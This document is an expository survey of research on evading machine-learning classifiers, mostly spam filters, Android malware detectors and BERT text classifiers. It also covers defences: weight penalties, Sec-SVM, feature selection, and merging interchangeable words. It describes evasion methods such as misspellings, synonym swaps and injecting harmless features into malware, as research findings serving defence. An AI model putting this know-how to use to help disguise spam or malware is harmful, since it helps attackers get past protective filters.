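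The middle row fits an attacker who makes small changes to every feature, for example by slightly blurring an image. An ordinary SVM already has the matching defence because it penalises the l2 norm (in practice its square). A spammer who wants to alter few words is closer to the first row.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved a version of this for SVM training in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. They let an opponent shift the training examples to do the most harm, within a total budget of c shared among them. As *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* restates the theorem, minimising the loss on the shifted examples is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus c times the matching norm of the weights. The main condition is that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Some example then always falls short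 of the required score, and the opponent does the most damage by using the entire budget on such examples, because each point of score they lose adds a full point of loss.

In evasion, unlike in this setting, each spam email has its own budget and nobody tampers with the legitimate mail. The theorem therefore supports the choice of penalty but does not guarantee that the classifier will catch any particular spam email.

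### Five penalties compared

*On Security and Sparsity* tested the argument by training SVMs with five penalties: the l2, infinity and l1 norms, a mixture of l1 and l2 called the elastic net, and a new "octagonal" penalty,

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

with ρ between 0 and 1. The name comes from the shape of the set of two-weight classifiers that have the same penalty. The octagonal penalty is meant for phones and other small devices, where a classifier with many zero weights needs less memory and time. An infinity-norm penalty tends to give almost every feature the same absolute weight, useful or not. The l1 part of the octagonal penalty pushes the less useful weights to zero, while the other part holds down the largest.

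One test used 200 words from the TREC 2007 emails. Another used malicious PDF files, with 114 features that count how often certain keywords occur. The simulated attacker knew the classifier and could add or remove words in emails, but could only add keywords to PDFs, since removing them might break the file. Each run used 500 items for training and 500 for testing, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

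The infinity-norm SVM lost accuracy most slowly in both tests. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. In a demonstration that altered an image of a 9 until it passed for an 8, the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs held up better against large changes to few pixels, while the l2 and elastic-net SVMs held up better against small changes to many, as expected from the table of penalties.

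The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the penalties, because the researchers tuned every SVM with a criterion that also rewarded even weights and zero weights. On the PDFs, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the ordinary one but scored lower on their simpler version of E, because this measure of evenness includes weights that an attacker who only adds keywords cannot exploit.

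### Can a few large weights be safer?

In *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) recommend l1 penalties against attackers who change few features. *On Security and Sparsity* borrows their distinction between sparse and dense attacks but gives the opposite advice. An l1 penalty gives most features zero weight, which may leave the attacker with a short list of targets, depending on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

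The best penalty to use in training depends partly on what the attacker knows. If a spammer doesn't know the filter's weights and picks K of n features at random, the expected drop in score is at most K/n times the sum of the absolute weights. An l1 penalty limits this sum directly, so it suits blind attacks of this kind. Most of the spammer's edits then change words that have zero weight.

The choice of penalty also depends on whether the attacker acts before or after training. Suppose spammers have already stopped writing "pills" and the owner trains the filter on the resulting mail. The word is now useless, so an l1 penalty will drop it, and the filter can rely on the words the spammers didn't change. A few nonzero weights are enough if the attacker doesn't respond to the new filter. The infinity norm is meant for an attacker who sees the trained weights and then responds to them.

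A third assumption concerns how many edits the attacker can make. The bound D × max |w_i| lets the attacker concentrate all the change on one feature, but a yes/no feature can change only once, so K edits can remove at most the combined weight of the K heaviest features. For a single edit that limit is the infinity norm of the weights, and for an attacker who can change every feature it is the l1 norm. One edit can lower the original toy filter's score by up to 4 points and the even filter's by up to 1.2, but five edits can lower either score by up to 6. Even weights protect against attackers who can make only a few edits, and they help less as that number grows.

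The argument for the infinity norm is stronger than the one for an l1 penalty when an informed attacker moves last and can make only a few changes, and the spam and PDF tests support this. An l1 penalty is easier to justify against attackers who are guessing or have already committed to an attack.

### Putting a ceiling on every weight

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applies the infinity-norm argument to Drebin, the Android malware detector. Its Sec-SVM (secure SVM) keeps the ordinary SVM's loss and l2 penalty but adds a hard limit for each feature:

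lower bound ≤ w_i ≤ upper bound

After each small training step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its bounds back to the nearest bound. Separate bounds for each feature would let the owner trust some features more than others, but the experiments used the same pair for every feature.

A ceiling on the weights is meaningful because the loss function penalizes every malicious app that scores below 1. Without that penalty, training could meet the ceiling by shrinking everything together. Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten, for example, makes the largest weight ten times smaller but changes no decision. With the penalty, if "pills" may count for no more than 1.5 points in the toy filter, training has to give other words more weight to make up the difference. If every absolute weight is capped at 0.5, an item with a score of 1 needs at least two changes to reach 0, and an item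 with a score of 5 needs at least ten.

The researchers chose the bounds by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking on the rest. They maximised the share of malware caught at a false positive rate of 1%, plus one hundredth of the average share caught under simulated attack. This small weight on security favoured bounds that barely reduced detection in normal use.

They tested Sec-SVM against five kinds of attacker, from the least informed to the most:

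- one who sends the malware unchanged;
- one who runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code but is not aimed at Drebin;
- one who copies the features that are common in harmless apps (mimicry);
- one who trains a substitute detector on a separate set of 30,000 apps;
- one who knows the exact weights.

In the last three cases, the attacker could add features and sometimes also remove them from the app's code. The attacker could not remove permissions or other entries from the manifest, the file that declares what the app needs.

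A fully informed attacker needed two changes to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's to the same level. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen is 7.5 times two. Sec-SVM's largest absolute weight was about 0.5, a fifth of the ordinary SVM's and half the averaged detector's. Sec-SVM also withstood more changes than the averaged detector.

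On unmodified apps, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than either of the other two classifiers. Obfuscating the apps with DexGuard made little difference to any of the three, and detection stayed at 90% or above. Someone defending only against generic obfuscation would therefore have no reason to prefer Sec-SVM to averaging.

The chosen bounds also allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so adding harmless features to an app lowered its score less than removing suspicious ones. The best attack on Sec-SVM therefore relied on removal, which is riskier for the attacker because a mistake can stop the app from working. However, mimicry with enough changes made malware and harmless apps nearly identical in their features, so no choice of weights could reliably separate them.

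### Do even explanations predict robustness?

Melis and colleagues included Sec-SVM when they compared how robust classifiers are with how even their explanations are. On both of their app collections, Sec-SVM detected slightly less unmodified malware than the other four algorithms, but attackers had to add more than 20 features on average to evade it.

They also compared apps within each algorithm. A detector may base its decision on a handful of features for one app and dozens for another, and the second app should be harder to disguise. Multiplying the gradient by an app's features captures how many of them the detector relies on.

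For one sample of FakeInstaller, malware that texts premium-rate numbers, each of the ten most influential features supplied about 3.4% to 3.5% of Sec-SVM's total. For an SVM with a curved boundary, the range was 3.5% to 10.4%. On a sample from another family, Plankton, the curved-boundary SVM also relied on many features, and evading it took at least 31 added features, close to the 39 needed for Sec-SVM.

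Across apps, the correlation between the evenness of explanations and robustness for Sec-SVM was 0.77 on the older collection and 0.61 on the newer one (1 is a perfect correlation). For ridge regression, another linear method, it was 0.47 and 0.18. Evenness is therefore a useful sign of robustness for some detectors but a poor one for others. Its advantage is speed, because each explanation takes one gradient calculation and no simulated attack.

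### Attacks that produce working apps

The figure of fifteen changed features comes from a test that changed entries in a list without building an app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, attacked Sec-SVM with actual Android code. They cut slices of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malware behind a condition that is never true, so the added code never runs. Drebin still counts the new features because it inspects apps without running them.

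Every attempt by Pierazzi and colleagues to evade the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM succeeded, except on apps where their software tools failed. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but one slice of code brings in many features at once, so the modified apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the ordinary SVM. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection.

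Their results also suggest a larger drop in detection of unmodified malware. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330, or 90%, and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%. These counts are not at matched false positive rates, so some of the gap may come from where each detector's threshold was set. The weight limit they had chosen, 0.25, reduced the area under the ROC curve by no more than 2%, so a small loss on that overall measure can accompany a much larger drop in the share of malware caught.

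*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such apps still do what the malware was written to do. The group includes several of Sec-SVM's designers. When they ran Pierazzi and colleagues' released code on 100 apps, it produced four that evaded the ordinary SVM and none that evaded Sec-SVM. After one repair, every app evaded detection, but none of those tested ran properly. After a second repair, the apps ran, but at least 12 of the 50 tested no longer behaved like the originals.

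DroidBreaker, a more precise attack built by Scano and colleagues, weakens that possible case for Sec-SVM. It adds or disguises individual permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions, without importing whole slices of code. In their functionality test, 46 of 50 modified apps kept their original behaviour.

| Test by Scano and colleagues | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed on average, repaired code-slice attack, weights known | 20.7 | 26.6 |
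| Features changed on average, DroidBreaker, weights known | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Apps that evade within 10 queries, weights unknown, test apps from 2018 | 94% | 96% |
| Apps that evade within 10 queries, weights unknown, test apps from 2020–2022 | 95% | 95% |

Both attacks always succeeded when the attacker knew the weights. DroidBreaker needed about six times as many changes against Sec-SVM, roughly the ratio in the original test, so limiting the weights still works as its designers intended. But a program can easily make six changes automatically. The ratio was smaller for the code-slice attack because each slice adds features the attacker may not need.

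Sec-SVM gave no measurable protection in the tests where the attacker did not know the weights. In those tests, the attacker could make up to 300 modifications at once and had little reason to make fewer. Capping each weight limits the damage from each change, which helps only if the attacker can make few changes.

More recent defences assume an attacker who makes more changes. A 2025 contest on Drebin features ranked detectors by how much malware they caught after 100 changes per app, with at most 1% false positives. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the winning entry, a sequence of neural networks whose training data included altered apps.

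Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *More Is Never Less* that the weakness comes from adding up evidence at all. If harmless features can lower the total, enough of them will cancel the malicious ones, however small each weight is. Their detector, MalSets, converts every feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position across all features. The final score can never fall when one of those values rises, so adding features to an app cannot make it look safer.

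None of the five families of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded MalSets, and on unmodified apps it matched the best existing detectors. In earlier detectors, the same guarantee had lowered detection rates, by about 13% in one study of Windows malware. However, the guarantee covers only additions. Their threat model excludes removal and disguise, and DroidBreaker uses disguise as well as addition.

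## What is feature cross-substitution, and why can dropping features help the attacker?

Lowd and Meek's distance cost treats every changed feature as a separate loss to the attacker. A spammer who replaces "cash" with "money" changes two features, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, but the sales pitch stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik use the term feature cross-substitution for replacing one feature with another that serves essentially the same purpose.

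In email, synonyms are the obvious substitutes, but altered spellings provide many more, such as "claerance" for "clearance" or a zero for the letter "o". Attackers who write malicious scripts have similar options because many Unix commands have substitutes. A script can display a text file with "less", "more" or "cat", and copy one with "cp file1 file2" or "cat file1 > file2". A detector that has learned to treat "cp" as a sign of malicious code may miss a script that does the same copying with "cat".

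Li and Vorobeychik propose two defences, one that merges interchangeable features and one that models the attackers' responses during training. They also argue that feature selection, the common practice of keeping only the most informative features, makes evasion easier.

### A cost that allows for swaps

Li and Vorobeychik give each feature i an equivalence class F_i, the set of features that the attacker can use interchangeably with i, including i itself. If x is the ideal instance and x′ the message the attacker sends, the cost is

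c(x′, x) = Σ_i min a_i |x′_j − x_i|, with the minimum taken over every j in F_i for which x′_j ≠ x_j

The coefficient a_i is the same as in the distance cost, x_i is the original value of feature i, and x′_j is the new value of feature j. For each feature i, the formula considers only the members of its class that the attacker changed, and uses the one whose new value is closest to x_i. A class with no changed features adds nothing to the cost. If every feature is alone in its class, the formula gives the ordinary distance cost.

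Suppose "cash" and "money" form a class, every a_i is 1, and the ideal instance contains "cash" but not "money".

| Attacker's edit | New value of "cash" | New value of "money" | Distance cost | Equivalence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cash" with "money" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "cash" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add "money" and keep "cash" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the swap, "cash" originally had the value 1, which "money" now has, so the difference is 0. "Money" originally had the value 0, which "cash" now has, so that difference is also 0. If the attacker deletes "cash" without replacing it, a difference of 1 counts against the attacker.

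The formula is only a rough measure in larger classes. If "funds" also belongs to the class, adding "money" to the ideal instance has a cost of 2 instead of 1, because the unmatched word counts once for "money" and again for "funds". The formula can also underestimate the cost. Once the attacker has deleted one member of a class and inserted another, other changes in that class add nothing to the total, so a spammer could delete four synonyms and insert a fifth at a cost of zero.

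The choice of cost function affects how many attackers give up. A spammer with a cost budget of 1 can't make the swap under the distance cost but can under the equivalence cost. When Li and Vorobeychik compared the two on the public Enron email collection, allowing letter substitutions made the cost of attacks much lower, and the reduction grew with the size of the classes. A filter owner who relies on the distance cost will therefore underestimate how much spam gets through.

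### Are swaps free?

Even good substitutes can make a message unconvincing if there are too many of them. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the 2014 paper, pointed out that at some point not even gullible readers would believe the message. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the equivalence classes should account for this, and that they had included a cost budget for the same reason. They considered the location of the limit an open question. But a budget can't limit swaps that have zero cost. Only narrower classes or a small cost for each swap would limit them.

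Experiments with readers suggest that the loss is substantial. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short film and business reviews, some of them altered by one of nine automatic word-swapping attacks. Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the clarity of the altered reviews at 2.6 and of the originals at 3.4. The more words an attack had changed, the more suspicious and less clear the text seemed. The percentages don't carry over directly to spam, because these attacks chose words automatically to fool a neural network, and a careful spammer could choose better ones.

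Many of the words that such attacks treat as synonyms are poor replacements. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. Only 20% fitted the sense of the original word in its sentence. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee identified the senses with software, so these figures are approximate. They still point to a weakness in fixed equivalence classes, since two words may be interchangeable in one message but not in another.

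When people edit spam by hand, they seem to prefer misspellings to synonyms. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 crowd workers to edit spam and phishing emails until they passed a naive Bayes filter. Each participant could make up to 20 submissions per task and earned more for staying close to the original. Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of the edits, and character substitutions for more than 45%. Some of these character substitutions were accidental, because many unrelated words differ by only a few letters. However, more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced words that are not in the dictionary.

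Ke and colleagues scored some tasks with the distance cost and others with the equivalence cost, without telling participants which. Scores were 25% higher under the equivalence cost, which does not penalize substitutions. Part of that gain may reflect more lenient scoring. When the filter gave a random wrong answer 10% of the time, the gain was only 3% and not statistically significant, and participants made fewer substitutions.

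Crowd workers may have avoided synonyms because good ones take effort to find. Spammers can now leave that work to language models, which *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) describes as accessible and inexpensive.

### What a filter misses when it drops a word

Owners drop features to save computation and to avoid overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental patterns in its training data. They can remove the features before training or use an l1 penalty.

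Suppose "cash" appears in 30% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and "money" in 15% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. A naive Bayes filter that uses both words gives "cash" a weight of about 1.8 and "money" a weight of about 1.1, so replacing "cash" with "money" lowers the score by only 0.7. If the owner keeps only "cash", the more informative word, the same swap lowers the score by 1.8 because the filter no longer counts "money", though a reader still understands the offer.

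Keeping more words helps the filter only if the substitutes are themselves signs of spam. A misspelling that never occurred in the training data has no weight, however many features the filter uses. Keeping a substitute can even help the attacker if the word is more common in legitimate mail than in spam. If "money" had a weight of −0.5, the swap would lower the score by 2.3, more than if the filter ignored the word.

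Using fewer features can make evasion easier even when the attacker doesn't substitute synonyms. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary mail, but the attacker may need to change fewer words to evade it.

Machine learning textbooks usually divide a classifier's avoidable errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises when a classifier is too simple to capture the real pattern, and variance is the error that comes from overfitting. (This bias is unrelated to the constant b in a linear classifier.) Dropping features tends to increase bias and reduce variance, so owners look for the number of features with the lowest total error, usually by cross-validation.

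Li and Vorobeychik add evasion as a third source of error. Ordinary cross-validation can't detect this error because nobody has altered the test emails in response to the new filter. If adding features makes evasion harder, the best number of features under attack will be higher than cross-validation suggests.

### Testing filters with fewer features

Li and Vorobeychik looked for this effect in three public data sets.

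| Data set | Training items | Test items | Share to be caught | Features available | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (email) | 3,172 | 2,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam (email) | 1,158 | 289 | about 17% | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI (internet advertisements) | 476 | 119 | 80% | 200 | 5 to 200 |

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), an extended version of the work, describes the UCI data as 4,601 emails, about 30% of them spam, which does not match the 2014 description.

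For each feature, they calculated the share of legitimate items and the share of malicious items that contain it, and used the absolute difference as the feature's score. They then trained four classifiers on the n highest-scoring features: naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary, and a neural network. Because all four used the same features, differences between them did not depend on how each algorithm would have chosen its own.

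To simulate the attacker, Li and Vorobeychik adapted Lowd and Meek's search, which starts with a legitimate email and undoes unnecessary edits. Their version keeps an edit if an opposite change in the same equivalence class offsets it, because the swap uses none of the attacker's edit budget. That budget was limited, but the attacker could send unlimited test messages. In the main experiment, each class contained words that differed by at most two letters.

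Lowd and Meek's guarantee for the original search applies only to linear classifiers and the distance cost. The simulated attacker might have missed much lower-cost disguises against the curved SVM and the neural network, so the experiment may underestimate how easy those classifiers are to evade.

Li and Vorobeychik report that the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack, with either cost function. They also found that evasion could account for most of the test error, and in many cases the attack multiplied the error several times. If every attack succeeded, the error rate would be at least the share of malicious items in the data, which is 50% for Enron, 80% for the advertisements and about 17% for Ling-spam.

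Allowing substitutions made less difference than the theory might suggest. Another NeurIPS reviewer noticed that, at the same cost budget, the equivalence cost hardly increased the error more than the distance cost did. Li and Vorobeychik agreed that the effect was small for one- and two-letter changes. They said it was usually clearest at a cost budget of 5, because attackers fail under both cost functions when the budget is much smaller and succeed under both when it is much larger.

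On the Enron data, the error of all four classifiers rose as Li and Vorobeychik enlarged the classes by allowing changes of up to two, three and then four letters. But many of these swaps would not preserve the meaning. Changing two letters turns "cash" into "cost", and changing four can turn it into any other four-letter word, such as "work". The experiment therefore shows that filters do worse when more free swaps are available, but it probably overstates how many a spammer has.

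### Does the best number of features rise under attack?

The NeurIPS reviewer who had raised the problem of excessive swapping also doubted the main result. The reviewer wrote that the claimed shift towards more features was not obvious in most of the plots, and that an unbiased reader might conclude there was usually no shift. The reviewer therefore asked whether the third source of error existed.

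Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves are nearly flat around their lowest point. In such cases, they followed the common practice of choosing the smallest number of features that reaches the lowest error. They argued that the shift was visible in most cases with this rule. They did not claim that it was universal, and named a plot in which evasion seemed not to affect the choice. Their point was "merely to identify that this phenomenon exists" and often matters.

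The reply weakens the claim, because the shift then depends partly on how the owner chooses among feature counts with equal error. Suppose a filter's error without an attack is the same at 100 features as at 500, and its error under attack is lowest at 400. An owner who picks the smallest number, 100, will be badly prepared for an attack, while one who had already chosen 500 would have little need to change. When the error curve is flat, small random differences between test sets can also move its lowest point a long way.

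The reviewer's broader doubt about whether evasion is a separate source of error is less convincing. In many of the tests, error rose sharply when the attacker could respond. Neither bias nor variance explains that rise, since the classifier and its training data stayed the same. It remains uncertain how much of this error an owner can avoid by keeping more features.

The experiment by Ke and colleagues offers some independent support. Participants scored lower when a larger share of an email's words were features of the filter. In a statistical model of the tasks with random wrong answers, raising that share by 10 percentage points roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block a submission. Ke and colleagues conclude that aggressive feature reduction can make evasion easier. However, they used the same 500-word filter throughout, so they compared ten different emails rather than filters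 with more or fewer features. Emails with many listed words may have been harder to disguise for other reasons.

### Choosing features with evasion in mind

An owner who can afford only a few features can still choose them with the attacker in mind. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that looks for the set of m features with the highest value of

G + λS

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, and S is its hardness of evasion, the average number of changes needed to disguise a malicious item. The owner sets λ, which controls how much security counts relative to accuracy. When λ is 0, security doesn't count, and the method is ordinary feature selection.

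Testing every possible set would take too long, so one version of the method, forward selection, builds the set one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each remaining feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier, and estimate its accuracy and hardness of evasion by cross-validation with simulated attacks.
3. Divide λ by the highest hardness found in this round, so that the security term is never larger than the original λ.
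4. Permanently add the feature that gives the highest total, and repeat from step 2 until the set has m features.

Suppose one candidate feature set has an accuracy of 0.97 and takes two edits to evade, while another has an accuracy of 0.96 and takes three. Ordinary selection would pick the first. If λ is 0.5 and three edits is the highest hardness in the round, the totals are about 1.30 and 1.46, so Zhang and colleagues' method picks the second. Another version, backward elimination, starts with all the features and uses the same total to decide which one to remove at each step.

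Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on spam and backward elimination on malicious PDF files.

| | Spam | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Data | TREC 2007 emails | 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files |
| Features to choose from | 500 words | counts of 114 keywords |
| Classifier | linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary |
| Training and test items per run | 2,500 each | 500 each |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
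| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attacker's limit | 20 words added or removed | 50 keywords added, none removed |

They measured how much malicious material each classifier caught at a false positive rate of 1%. For spam, they compared sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, their method and ordinary selection did not differ significantly. Under attack, their method was significantly better at every size, whether the attacker knew the filter's weights or had to train a substitute on 500 emails.

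Despite the improvement, attackers who knew which words the filter used could evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even if they worked from a substitute filter.

On the PDF files, the method also did better on average in most cases, but the results varied more between runs. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier. Against attackers with a substitute classifier, the advantage was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker added three or fewer keywords. It was not consistently significant for the largest set of 91 keywords, where ordinary selection had left out relatively little.

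The PDF results help explain when dropping features is safe. The method mainly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts to match a legitimate file. The attacker could have made the malware look harmless by adding keywords typical of legitimate files, but this no longer helps once the classifier drops those keywords. A smaller feature set can therefore be harder to evade than a larger one if the owner drops the features most useful to the attacker.

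Simulating the attacks takes a lot of computation. To choose 100 words out of 500, forward selection assesses 45,050 candidate sets. With five-fold cross-validation, that means training about 225,000 classifiers and simulating attacks on each. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because owners usually select features before deployment, when speed matters less.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether weight evenness could replace the simulations. Across 200 linear spam filters, each trained on 200 emails, evenness had almost no correlation with how hard a filter was to evade. They suggest that evenness fails because it doesn't account for which features occur in the data. This result challenges Kołcz and Teo's approach more directly than the mismatches in Biggio and colleagues' tables do, though classifiers trained on so few emails may differ in ways that those trained on more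 emails don't.

The spam experiment counts every changed word as one edit, so it does not fully account for cross-substitution. It treats a word with a dozen good synonyms outside the filter's vocabulary as just as hard to remove as a word with none. In principle, the filter's owner could calculate hardness of evasion with the equivalence cost instead, but would first have to decide which features are interchangeable.

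## Does merging interchangeable features into one protect the classifier?

If a filter gives "cash" a larger weight than "money", a spammer gains by swapping one for the other. The simpler of Li and Vorobeychik's two defences, equivalence-based classification (EBC), removes that gain by turning the two words into a single feature:

1. Divide the features into equivalence classes, so that each feature belongs to exactly one class.
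2. Replace each class with one new feature. If the original features are yes/no, the new one is 1 when the item contains any member of the class. If they are word counts, the new one is the sum of the members' counts.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the new features, and convert every incoming item in the same way before scoring it.

In the earlier example with "cash" and "money", if no training email contains both words, the merged feature occurs in 45% of spam (30% + 15%) and 10% of legitimate mail (5% + 5%). A naive Bayes filter gives it a weight of about 1.5.

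| The email contains | Points from separate features | Points from the merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| "cash" | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| "money" | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| both | 2.9 | 1.5 |

After the merge, replacing "cash" with "money" no longer changes the score. But a legitimate email that mentions "money" now gets 1.5 points instead of 1.1, the same as a spam email offering "cash". The filter also loses the extra evidence from an email that uses both words.

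With summed counts and a linear classifier, EBC is equivalent to giving every member of a class the same weight, because w(x_1 + x_2) = wx_1 + wx_2. In that sense, it applies Kołcz and Teo's idea within each class while letting weights differ between classes. It protects only against swaps within a class, so the spammer can still delete "cash" without replacing it, or add harmless words.

### Good results on Enron, poor ones on Ling-spam

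Li and Vorobeychik tested EBC against attackers with 5 test messages and a cost budget of 5, and against stronger ones with 10 test messages and a cost budget of 20. On the Enron emails, EBC often did significantly better than two earlier game-theoretic classifiers. On Ling-spam it did relatively poorly, although even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate there.

Li and Vorobeychik conclude only that EBC's performance depends on the data. One likely reason is that the share of spam differs between datasets. Suppose merging lets a filter catch an extra 10% of spam but makes it block an extra 2% of legitimate mail. On Enron, where half the emails are spam, catching more spam would cut the total error by 5 points and blocking more legitimate mail would add 1, for a net drop of 4. On Ling-spam, where a sixth are spam, each effect would be about 1.7 points, so they would cancel out.

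The other likely reason is that leaving out features did the ordinary filter little harm, so merging them could not improve it much. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Li and Vorobeychik noted that the ordinary SVM's error on Ling-spam was relatively flat over the range of feature numbers they tested. Neither explanation has been tested.

The attackers could also send far fewer test messages than Lowd and Meek's attackers. More test messages would not make swapping features within a class any more useful, but they would help an attacker find changes that EBC doesn't cover.

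A reviewer asked whether changing one or two letters was a reasonable stand-in for more sophisticated substitutions. Li and Vorobeychik replied that they meant it to illustrate the general point, and that a full analysis of other substitutions was beyond the paper's scope. The classifier's owner must therefore still decide what belongs in each class of interchangeable features, which is the hardest part of the method.

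### Classes that are too narrow or too wide

Similar words can form chains rather than separate groups. "Cash" is one letter away from "cast", and "cast" is one letter away from "cost". If the classifier's owner merges every pair of words that differ by one letter, all three end up in one class, and longer chains join words that have nothing in common. Splitting a chain into separate classes avoids this but leaves the attacker a swap that still changes the score.

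In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied this trade-off for misspellings. Their system replaces each word with a code for its class before a neural network processes the text. They call the classes stable if a word and its misspellings get the same code, and high-fidelity if different words keep different codes. Putting all words in one class is perfectly stable but useless, because every word then gets the same code. Fidelity is highest when each word has its own class, but this offers little protection.

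Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who may make one change to each word: insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place. Both "at" and "aunt" can then become "aut", so full stability requires them to share a class. They built one set of classes by grouping all words connected through a chain of such shared typos. They built a second, more balanced set by starting with every word in its own class and repeatedly making the merger that most improved a weighted sum of stability and fidelity, until no merger helped. Frequent words count for more in both measures. In their illustration, the balanced classes keep "at" and "about" apart, but protect the rarer word "abet" less.

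They built the classes from 100,000 common words and used them with BERT, a widely used language model, on six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

| System | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with fully linked classes | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced classes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

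The comparison understates the advantage of merging. The attack on the first two systems tried only a small share of the possible misspellings, so a more thorough attacker might do better, whereas the figures for the merged classes already assume the worst case. Even the sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted misspellings, but they reduce to so few codes that Jones and colleagues could check them all.

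The balanced classes lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10 points. The loss was 4 points for recognising paraphrases and more than 15 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so merging does more harm where exact wording matters. A spam filter's owner, who can tolerate few false positives, would have to check this loss before adopting such wide classes.

Attackers can also invent variants that fall outside every class. The guarantee covers one change per word, and the system replaces any token it can't match with a blank marker, so a spammer who misspells a word more heavily effectively deletes it. The owner could treat an unusual number of blanks as a warning sign. Unlike a fixed list of known variants, a rule such as "one letter changed" at least covers misspellings that nobody has used yet.

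### Merging synonyms

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to synonyms. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The Synonym Encoding Method goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code, the method gives it the code of the nearest close neighbour that has one, or uses the word itself as the code if none does. It then gives the same code to any close neighbours that still lack one.

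The classifier's owner chooses how close a word must be to count as a neighbour. On film reviews, accuracy under attack rose as Wang and colleagues widened this limit, peaked, and then fell as the classes began to include words that were not synonyms. With the best setting, attacks that swap synonyms hardly affected BERT on these reviews. Yang, Wang and He, who had all helped design the original method, repeated the test in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) with an attacker who could choose from up to eight neighbours of each word instead of four.

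| BERT on film reviews | No attack | Greedy attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2019 test | 92.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Synonyms merged, 2019 test | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary, 2022 test | 92.4% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Synonyms merged, 2022 test | 89.9% | 72.3% | 70.5% |

Merging still helped a lot against the stronger attacker, but the near-perfect protection in the first test had depended on a short list of substitutes. The tests also used different samples of reviews, which may explain a little of the drop in protection.

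Yang and colleagues point out another weakness, which involves words with several meanings. "Substantial", for example, belongs with two different groups of synonyms. A method that gives each word one code can place it in only one group, so swapping it with a word from the other group still changes the input. Merging the two groups would prevent this, but it would also treat words with different meanings as equal.

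Words in a class may not be synonyms in every context. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words, and a neural network's accuracy at identifying the topic fell by only 2.4%. This is weak reassurance for a spam filter, because a spammer deliberately changes the few words that matter most. Random errors rarely remove all of the many clues to a news article's topic.

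Moving synonyms closer together without making them identical avoids some of the problem. Yang and colleagues trained the embeddings to do this while also moving unrelated words apart. In the 2022 test, BERT's accuracy was then about 81% under both attacks and 91.3% without one. Accuracy without an attack was lowest when they moved synonyms together but didn't push other words apart, probably because words with several meanings pulled unrelated words into the same cluster.

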